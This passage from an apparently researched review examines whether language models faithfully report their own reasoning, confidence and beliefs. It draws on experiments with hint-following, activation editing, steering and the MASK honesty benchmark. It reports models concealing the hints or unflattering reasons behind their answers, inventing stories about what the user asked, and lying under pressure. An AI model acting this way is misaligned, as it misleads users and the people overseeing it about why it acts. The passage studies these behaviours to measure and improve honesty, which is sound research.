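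Later studies tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before a separate answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the hint. In 11.8% of them, the model didn't acknowledge the hint in either its thinking or its answer. Models often mentioned a hint in their thinking but left it out of the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, however, they acknowledged it in both places in 58.8% of cases.

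These rates depend on the grading method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of cases according to one method and 82.6% according to another. Such studies also measure only what a model volunteers, and a model that leaves out a hint might still name it if asked.

### Asking for the reason

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model for lists that nearly always included Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then wrote a reason for omitting him into the model's thinking, as if the model had produced it. An extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, and a plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

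| Model | Still listed the item: extreme reason | Still listed the item: plausible reason | Named the planted reason: extreme | Named the planted reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time. When they did not name the planted reason, they gave others, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

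The percentages in the last two columns may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question only when the planted reason had changed the answer, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, which is the number of all runs with a planted reason. If they counted every run, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% is a share of a total that includes many runs in which it still listed the item. Its rate among changed answers could then be as high as 63% (35.3 / 56.4).

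Even so, Qwen3-235B named plausible reasons about four times as often as extreme ones. Both kinds were in its written thinking, so the gap isn't due to trouble observing its internal state. More likely, the model avoids giving reasons that make it look bad. So asking directly is not enough to get an honest explanation, even when the cause is in the text.

### Editing what the user seems to have asked for

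An activation edit leaves no such text for the model to reread. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (November 2026), Ou used one to change the topic a model treats as the user's request.

To plant the idea of a quark in a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou first ran the model on "Write a haiku about a quark" and recorded its activations at the last few positions of the prompt. Ou then removed a component that prompts generally share, which left one vector for each layer. While the model processed the cellphone prompt, Ou added these vectors at the same positions, across a range of layers. The edit stopped when the reply began. In one version of the experiment, the model had to quote the request back word for word. In the other, it reasoned and wrote the haiku as usual.

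Ou tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. When the prompt gave no warning, the models quoted back the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. When asked for a haiku, two models usually ran out of space before finishing. The other four wrote about the planted topic in 95 of 96 attempts.

Ou also added warnings to the prompt. One repeated the true topic: "Wait, something is off: the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone." Another told the model to reread the request, and a third said only that something was off. In the table below, the first two results columns cover the four models that finished their haikus, and the last column covers only R1-Qwen-7B, with 24 chains of reasoning for each warning.

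| Warning | Haiku about the true topic only | Haiku about both topics | Reasoning that invents an action by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | Not counted |
| Something is off | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Reread the request | 4% | 13% | 33% |
| Names the true topic | 3% | 5% | 46% |

In one example, the user had asked about a quark and the planted topic was antibiotics. The model reasoned that the user had first asked for a quark and then "corrected themselves and said antibiotics", and it went on to write about antibiotics. Across all three warnings, 29% of the 72 chains contained an invented story like this. The rest kept to the planted topic without explaining the conflict.

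This is a small sample for a claim about how models explain themselves, since all the stories come from one model and eight topic pairs. A judge model labelled the chains, and Ou, the sole author, checked the grading by labelling 24 of them independently. Their labels matched on 21. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The wording of the warning may also have encouraged the stories. "Wait, something is off" sounds like a user correcting an earlier message. If the model's activations already represent a request for antibiotics, a correction by the user would reasonably explain the two topics. The stories were most common with the warning that sounded most like a correction. One test would be to write both topics into the prompt, without an edit, and count how often the model describes a correction.

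### A belief about the request, or a steered topic?

Ou concludes that the edit changes the model's belief about what the user asked. The edit may instead make one topic so dominant that the model uses it wherever it needs a topic. Having the model quote the user's request can't separate these explanations, because a model with "quark" strongly active would write "quark" in both the haiku and the quotation.

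Several controls favor Ou's reading, though each has another explanation:

- **Planting a different concept.** In R1-Qwen-7B, the average probability of words for the measured concept was 0.84 when Ou planted that concept and 0.05 when Ou planted another. This rules out a general disturbance, but an ordinary steering vector would also be specific to its concept.
- **Leaving the request untouched.** Ou moved the request and warning earlier in the prompt and edited only the later instruction to quote the request. The model still quoted the planted topic for seven of the eight pairs. The edit had therefore not damaged its record of the true topic, but it still acted just before the model had to name one.
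- **Asking for the wrong topic in text.** Ou wrote the planted topic into the prompt instead of injecting it, and kept the warning that named the original topic. R1-Qwen-7B followed the warning for six of eight pairs. The edit was therefore stronger than a written request, as a sufficiently strong steering vector would be too.
- **Ordinary steering.** A difference-in-means vector produced repetitive text in 26 of 32 settings and never a coherent haiku on the planted topic. But Ou kept this vector on throughout the reply, while the main edit stopped before it. A fairer comparison would give both vectors the same timing.

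Other results are better explained by the edit steering the topic than by it planting a belief about the request. If one belief controlled both the quotation and the haiku, the two should usually agree. When warned, the models mentioned the true topic in 90 quotations, but in 83 of those cases the haiku didn't follow it.

The same method also works when the prompt contains no request that the model could hold a belief about. Ou gave a model a repeated string of random tokens and planted activations from a different random string. The model then tended to continue with a token from the planted string. The edit can therefore replace content that the model is about to copy, and the quote-back task also requires copying.

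The edit can plant an instruction as well as a topic. When it planted an instruction to reply in French, R1-Qwen-7B wrote in French and, when challenged, insisted that the user had asked for it. These are single examples, but it is harder to explain why a model defends an instruction by pointing to one dominant word.

A better test would use questions whose answers depend on the request but don't name its topic. For example, the experimenter could ask whether the user wanted a poem about something sold in shops. If the model treated the request as about a quark, it should answer "no", even though the word "quark" doesn't directly favor that answer. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence shows that the planted topic controls the answer and the quotation, but not that the model has a belief about the request.

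Even if the edit does plant a belief, the model's explanation is only partly wrong. If the explanation is that it wrote about quarks because the user asked for them, that correctly describes how the model's activations represent the request. But it is wrong about what the user asked for, and it leaves out the experimenter's edit that produced the representation.

### Preferences and habits planted by training

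Reports about planted causes can be much more accurate when the cause is a preference. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. Each option had five attributes, and random weights from −100 to 100 determined the choice:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here x is the value of an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. Suppose only two attributes mattered, with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area. A condo with the maximum of both would score 80 − 50 = 30. One with medium ceilings and the minimum floor area would score 80 × 0.5 = 40, so Macbeth would choose the smaller condo.

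The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. Reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models before training correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses could not explain the result.

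With a correlation of 0.54, the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so they were informative but far from complete. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected, because learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) gives a simple example of this side effect. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use arbitrary words as the first or second word of its replies. Without further training, the model became better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" It could do this by associating the new words with any question about its replies, without examining how it produces them.

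Betley and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models can describe broader habits. Models they trained on examples of risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although no example included such a description. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives another of their cases, in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

Models are much worse at reporting habits that nobody planted. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including how often they gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of each situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI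 agents in general" correlated with their own behavior just as well, at 0.28.

The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. The difference may be because Betley and colleagues planted a strong, uniform habit, whereas ordinary behavior varies between situations.

### Does lasting training make the difference?

Plunkett and Betley changed the weights, whereas Ou's edit was momentary. A momentary edit can also reproduce the reports Betley and colleagues found. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on open models. They also used the behavioral training examples to optimise a single steering vector, which they added to an unmodified model.

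Both the finetuned and the steered models described themselves as risk-seeking in every response the researchers scored. For insecure code, the rates of correct self-descriptions were 85% after finetuning a single layer and 87% with the vector. The vectors for risk and insecure code had nearly unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other produced few correct descriptions (10% to 22%). This result counts against a general ability to observe trained habits. A vector that favors risk may simply make "risk" the likely answer to a question such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"

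Lasting training can also fail to produce accurate reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random preferences on open Qwen3 models. All sizes learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. In a tuned version of that model, accurate choices came long before accurate reports:

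| Training steps | Correlation of choices with target weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers removed the trained changes from successive layers and found that the later version relied on changes five or six layers earlier in the network. They then tested whether the location of the changes matters by training only some layers of a 40-layer model that had reported its preferences poorly. Its reports were much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained the later layers too. The preferences may have to form early enough in the network for the components that produce reports to use them.

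Next, they compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that didn't. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones (1 would mean identical patterns). The groups overlapped, so this measure can't establish whether an individual model reports accurately. But the results suggest that accuracy depends less on how long an edit lasts than on whether the planted cause reaches the components that produce the report.

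The questions also differed between experiments. Plunkett asked which factors guided a choice, not where those factors came from. Ou's models did well by that standard, naming the topic that guided the haiku in 47 of 48 cases. They failed to identify the topic's origin, but nobody asked Plunkett's models whether Macbeth's condo preferences came from training. The two studies therefore don't show that training produces accurate explanations and activation edits produce false ones.

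### Training models to explain themselves

Training on correct reports has produced the largest improvements. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training also improved reports of preferences the researchers had not planted, for new characters such as Jean Valjean. For these preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

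In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether they changed Qwen3-8B's answers. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B and one Llama model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. An explanation counted as correct only if both parts were right. In a second task, the models predicted the effects of activation patching.

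| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of the hint | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Llama also learned to predict the effects, so much of the gain did not require access to Qwen's internal states. Qwen predicted them better, which suggests that it used information about itself, but a comparison with one other model can't establish how general this advantage is. Like the model that Binder and colleagues trained to predict its own behavior, Qwen might have worked out both answers internally and compared them.

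Other researchers train models to describe their own finetuning, which is closer to asking where a state came from. These models can memorise their training examples. *WaXup* (2026) reduces this memorisation by blending the weights of finetuned models to create more examples, which raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points on models held out from training.

High accuracy after training doesn't show that a report depends on the state it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to report how active one of its neurons was at a given word. The reports closely matched the natural values. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value during a run, reports about neurons in late layers mostly didn't follow the change. The model had learned to predict the value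 from other information that usually accompanied it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass.

They fixed most of the problem by planting values during training as well as testing:

total loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on planted values + penalty for changing ordinary outputs

Here w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between natural and planted values. A model whose reports don't depend on the neuron can't reduce the second error, because the planted values are random. This training made reports follow the planted values much better and improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training, so the model had learned to read particular signals rather than its activations in general.

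The same check would work for trained preferences. An experimenter could teach an open model to report Macbeth's weights, then use an activation edit to reverse his preference for high ceilings. If the model's choices changed but its reports did not, it would be repeating a learned description. If both changed, the reports would depend on the preference guiding the choices.

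## Does stated confidence follow edited confidence?

Tang and colleagues could measure how closely a model's reports followed a planted value because both were numbers. Stated confidence can also be a number, and getting it takes no special training because most models will give a percentage when asked how sure they are. That percentage can change by degrees, whereas a model either names an injected concept or misses it. If stated confidence depends on an internal state, a larger edit to that state should move the percentage proportionally further, and a reversed edit should move it the other way.

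"Confidence" can mean several things, however. Suppose a user asks what a hare's nest is called, and the model correctly answers "form". With invented numbers, the main measures might be:

| Measure | What it is | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | The figure the model states when asked how sure it is | 95% |
| Token probability | The probability the model gave to "form" as it wrote the answer | 62% |
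| Internal confidence | An estimate in the activations of whether the answer is right, as read by a probe | 70% |
| Calibration | How well stated confidence matches accuracy over many questions | A gap of 35 points, if 60 of 100 answers stated at 95% are right |

Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and averaging the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

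ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when researchers use it to compare those two groups instead of edited and sham runs, and this model scores 0.5.

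### Turning the number up and down

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered stated confidence directly. They asked models to rate their chances of solving a problem without solving it, and added notes to the prompt that made the ratings vary widely. They made a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings of the same problems, and added it while the model wrote its rating. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average stated confidence was:

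| Steering strength | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, mathematics problems | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Assistant version, same method | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.8 |

The base model's ratings rose fairly steadily with the edit. The assistant's rating started at 87.8%, so the strongest edits could lower it by 76 points but raise it by only eight. An experimenter who tested only upward edits might wrongly conclude that the edits hardly affected the rating.

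Percentages also change less near the ends of the scale. An edit that adds 1 to the log-odds of being right, log(p / (1 − p)), moves 50% to 73% but 95% only to 98%. Equal edits should therefore produce equal changes in log-odds, not in percentage points.

This experiment doesn't show that the rating reports the model's internal state. The vector was made partly from notes about how confident to be, so it may encode an instruction to sound sure. The edit was also active while the model was generating the rating. A stronger test would edit the model before the prompt gave any sign that a rating would be requested.

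### Where Gemma forms its rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran such a test on Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate its confidence in the answer using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma's activations at the line break depend only on the text up to that point, so they can't reflect the request for a rating that follows. If Gemma computes its confidence only when asked, editing the activations at the line break should not change the rating.

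They made a steering vector from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector didn't simply separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They scaled it to 3% of the activation's length, then multiplied it by 2 or 5.

In a patching experiment, researchers erased the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other questions, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time.

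| Position | Steering | Restoring the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the answer | No effect | No recovery |
| First token of the answer | No effect | Not tested |
| Last token of the answer | Changed the rating | Not tested |
| Line break after the answer | Changed the rating, most at layers 21–25 | Recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence at layer 25 |
| Token after the line break | No effect | No recovery |
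| Colon within the instructions | No effect | Not tested |
| Final colon, just before the rating | Changed the rating, most at layers 30–35 | Recovered nearly all of it in late layers |

The final colon's recovery is unsurprising, because its activation turns directly into the rating. The line break is more informative because edits there worked at earlier layers. This suggests that Gemma forms its confidence as it finishes the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it when it gives a rating.

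To trace this path, the researchers blocked attention between particular token positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Blocking the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to reassess the answer at the final colon.

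The information probably takes other paths too. With the longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the final colon made no difference, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens between them. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, replacing the line break's activations with an average had no effect, although patching and swapping them did. The model's written reasoning also contained information about its confidence.

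The line break might store something about the answer, such as its subject, that correlates with high confidence. The researchers tested this by copying line-break activations between questions. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar ratings.

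Gemma's rating also reflected more than its token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's probabilities, such as their average and minimum, explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and line-break activations explained a further 38%. A probe could also read confidence at the token after the line break, but steering there had no effect, so Gemma's rating did not depend on the information at that token.

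Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their edits produced unnatural activations. At the line break, activations from different questions usually have a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. At strength 2, the edited activation had a similarity of 0.999 to the original. At strength 5, it fell to 0.992 or 0.994, which is outside the usual range, although Kumaran and colleagues describe all the edits as within it. More reassuringly, edits at the next token caused a similar departure but didn't change the rating.

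### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In a self-report test, the planted state should affect behavior as well as the report. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether models answer a question or abstain. Using 1,000 factual questions with four options each, they measured confidence in two ways before letting the models abstain. One was verbal confidence, which they asked the models for in a separate run. The other was calibrated confidence, a token probability rescaled to match accuracy on other questions.

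Rescaling divides the model's scores by a constant, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o, before turning them into probabilities. If there were only two options and their scores differed by 4.1, rescaling would lower the leading option's probability from 98% to 73%.

The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Its confidence predicted abstention roughly ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its wording did.

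GPT-4o didn't simply apply thresholds it was given, however. When the researchers told it to answer only above a certain confidence, its calibrated confidence and the threshold at which it abstained half the time fitted this line:

threshold ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it still abstained half the time under an instruction that required only about 46% confidence.

In the causal test, researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence, 28.2% without an edit, and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes, so the edit mainly changed how readily Gemma answered. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in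 the rule linking confidence to abstention.

This is weaker evidence about confidence than it appears, because the vector may simply be a direction for choosing to answer. The researchers built it from the difference between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The 67% figure has a similar problem. It counts a lower probability of the "abstain" option as a change in confidence, but that probability also helps determine whether Gemma abstains. A vector taken from questions with no option to abstain would be a fairer test.

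The two measures of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for the other, in all four models they analysed. To see whether one internal state lay behind both, they trained probes on Gemma's activations just before the answer:

| What the probe predicted | Variance explained by activations | Gain over the other confidence measure |
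|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 39% | 27 points |
| Calibrated confidence | 58% | 45 points |

Calibrated confidence by itself accounts for about 12% of the variance in verbal confidence (39 − 27). Once the probe had the activations, adding either measure improved its prediction of the other by less than 0.3 points. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. But an activation contains thousands of numbers, and a probe could read two separate signals from it as easily as two aspects of one signal.

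The two Gemma experiments also gave different results for steering at the position just before the answer. It changed whether the model abstained on multiple-choice questions, but it didn't change stated confidence in the trivia experiment. This may be because the multiple-choice model had already seen the possible answers by then. Still, an edit may change a model's decision without changing its self-report, so experimenters should measure both after the same edit.

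*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a representation formed after the answer predicted abstention better than stated confidence did, and that changing this representation could alter the later decision. On this account, a stated percentage partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

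### Components that inflate the rating

If a rating follows readiness to commit, it can be high for a wrong answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible for such ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. They compared the scores the model assigned to high ratings with those it assigned to low ones, so they could detect a shift even when the final rating stayed the same.

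The researchers took wrong answers that the models had rated highly and replaced them with the correct ones. Where this made the rating fall sharply, they traced which connections between components had produced the high rating. In Qwen, 3,000 of the 527,743 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The main components were feed-forward blocks in the later layers. In Llama, two attention heads near the middle of the network also mattered.

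It may seem odd that the truth lowered confidence. A control experiment on Qwen suggests why. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement across many such questions:

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
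| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Any replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount. In these cases, the rating depended on whether the model's own answer was still there, and hardly at all on whether the replacement was right. But the researchers had selected cases where inserting the correct answer lowered confidence. When they traced cases where it raised confidence, they found none of the same components among the ten most important. The inflating components are therefore only part of what determines a rating.

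Weakening those components made the ratings much better calibrated. On one set of questions, steering reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 and left its Brier score at 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). But a model that was right on 20% of questions and always stated 20% confidence would score about the same, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Steering may have lowered the ratings to a suitable average without making them much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

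### When almost every answer gets 95%

Some models' stated confidence is nearly constant when they are simply asked for a percentage, which leaves little variation to study. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their usable replies, and two never went below 50%.

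The models still had information that their ratings didn't reflect. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several ways of separating Gemma 3 4B's right answers from its wrong ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over first tokens scored 0.701, and probes scored 0.62 to 0.84. Finetuning the model on how often it had answered each question correctly in ten attempts raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.774. But nearly all the new ratings were either 5% or 95%, and accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

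Larger models can also give uninformative confidence ratings. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models judge authors' ages, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0 with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Claude Fable 5's confidence was slightly higher when it was right (a correlation of 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. These results come from one unusual task.

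### A real link, but a distorted report

A report can depend on an internal state and still describe it badly. Suppose a model's stated confidence followed this rule:

stated confidence = 90 + 0.1 × internal confidence

If raising internal confidence from 20% to 80% always raised the reported confidence from 92% to 98%, the experimenter would find a perfect causal link. But a user would see a reported confidence of 92% for an answer in which the model's internal confidence was 20%. The report would meet Lindsey's grounding condition but not his accuracy condition. Experimenters should therefore give the starting level and the size of the change, as well as whether the reported confidence changed.

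Miao and Ungar found a more complicated distortion in Qwen2.5 7B. The probe direction for accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one for stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). When they compared average activations instead, the two directions were somewhat aligned if the model only had to rate itself (0.26), but largely opposed if it also had to solve the problem (−0.63).

The experimenters used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to be right, then used a steering vector to push its stated confidence to that level. For Llama on mathematics problems, this reduced expected calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7%. The corrected ratings aren't evidence of introspection, because the experimenters supplied the connection between the estimate and the report.

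An edit meant to raise a model's confidence can lower it instead. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) edited LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it left to right. Pushing its activations toward a probe's "correct" direction made the model endorse its own answer less. Random edits of the same size raised endorsement, but by much less, and accuracy didn't change. An experimenter who used this direction to plant confidence would therefore get the opposite effect, although endorsement here was a probability rather than a stated percentage.

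### Introspection or ordinary judgement?

Gemma's line-break result is good evidence that a rating can depend on a state the model formed before it was asked for the rating. Not all numerical reports work this way. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering models' emotional states changed their ratings of those states, but that the question also altered the states, and the ratings mostly followed the altered states.

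Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's confidence is a second-order judgement, meaning the model evaluates its answer separately from producing it. Their evidence is that the confidence rating contains information beyond the token probabilities, and that editing activations just before the answer doesn't change it. But the same results would follow if Gemma read the question and answer and judged whether the answer fit the question, as it could with anyone else's answer. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

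*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than as a user's, whether or not it was right. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. But the conversation shows who gave the answer, so a model could favor its own answers without access to its internal states.

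A model with useful private information about its answers should predict its own mistakes better than other models can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each other's answers were right. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. This suggests that models have little privileged access to whether their answers are correct, but a model could still have privileged access to its own confidence if that confidence were a poor guide to correctness.

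An edit at the line break separates these possibilities better. As with concept injection, the text stays the same, so the change in Gemma's rating must depend on something that someone reading the text can't see. But Gemma could still be converting a signal into a number without representing that signal as its own confidence.

As with the bias toward "yes", researchers could check whether the edit also raises an unrelated rating, such as one of the answer's length. A harder test would raise Gemma's confidence in an answer it had little evidence for, then ask Gemma whether it was more confident than the evidence justified. A model that represented its confidence separately from the evidence could detect the mismatch, but there would be no particular reason to expect a "yes" from one that only converted the signal into a rating.

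## Can planted beliefs test a model's honesty?

A model may misreport its state because it can't observe that state. It may also have the right answer but give a different one, for example because a customer would prefer the different answer. An experimenter has to know what the model believes as well as what it reports to tell these two cases apart.

A model is honest when it says what it believes, even if the belief is false. For example, a model that believes professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it believed 350°F and wrote 450°F to please a client, it would be lying. Honesty also doesn't require introspection. A model can answer honestly about cakes by saying what it takes to be true about them, without representing that it believes this. A model that misjudges its own confidence is bad at introspection, but it isn't lying.

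### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement S that differs from the speaker's belief B and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
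2. The researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent.
3. A judge model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares S with B and B with the truth.

Ten well-known models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60), so a test of factual accuracy alone would have missed the lower honesty.

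MASK's weak point is that it takes B, the model's belief, to be the answer the model gives without pressure, so the answer key is itself a self-report. A model that always hid its belief would give the same false answer with and without pressure, and MASK would score it as honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases, but this compares one self-report with another.

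Pressure may also change the model's belief, so Ren and colleagues excluded prompts with phrases like "new evidence suggests". In 27% of the examples, by Scale AI's count, the situation supplies the fact, which amounts to planting a belief through the prompt. But models easily give up claims planted this way, so a false statement may mean that the model never accepted the fact.

### Crossing a planted belief with a reason to lie

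An experimenter who plants a belief knows what it should be without asking the model. She could use synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to train one copy of a model on documents in which professional bakers use 350°F and another on documents in which they use 450°F. She would then ask each copy what temperature professionals use, with and without an incentive to misreport. To create the incentive, she might have the model write advertisements for a company whose ovens only reach 300°F.

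| Planted claim | No incentive | Incentive to say 300°F |
|---|---|---|
| True (350°F) | 350°F: honest and accurate | 350°F: honest and accurate; 300°F: lie |
| False (450°F) | 450°F: honest error; 350°F: the edit probably failed | 450°F: honest error; 300°F: lie; 350°F: the edit probably failed |

The incentive favors a third temperature, 300°F, to distinguish a lie from a failed edit. If the company wanted the model to say 350°F, that answer from the second copy could mean either that the edit had failed or that the model was lying by stating the real temperature while believing another. An answer of 300°F contradicts both the real temperature and the planted one, so it is a lie whether or not the edit worked, provided that the pressure hasn't changed the model's belief.

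Suppose the second copy, under pressure, answered 450°F in 45 of 100 runs, 300°F in 35 and 350°F in 20. A fact-checker would count 80 false statements, but only 35 of them, the 300°F answers, would be lies.

If the second copy answers 350°F, the experimenter needs a further check, because the model might believe 450°F but give the answer it expects people to want. Tests of belief depth can help. For example, if the model writes 450°F into a bakery's oven software, it probably holds the planted belief and is misreporting it. The experimenter could also give the model this task after it has answered 300°F, to see whether the pressure changed its belief.

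Prompt-conditioned SDF would let one model hold either belief, but its planted facts survived push-back in only about half of conversations. Pressure meant to make the model lie might therefore remove the belief instead.

### Does honesty steering change honesty?

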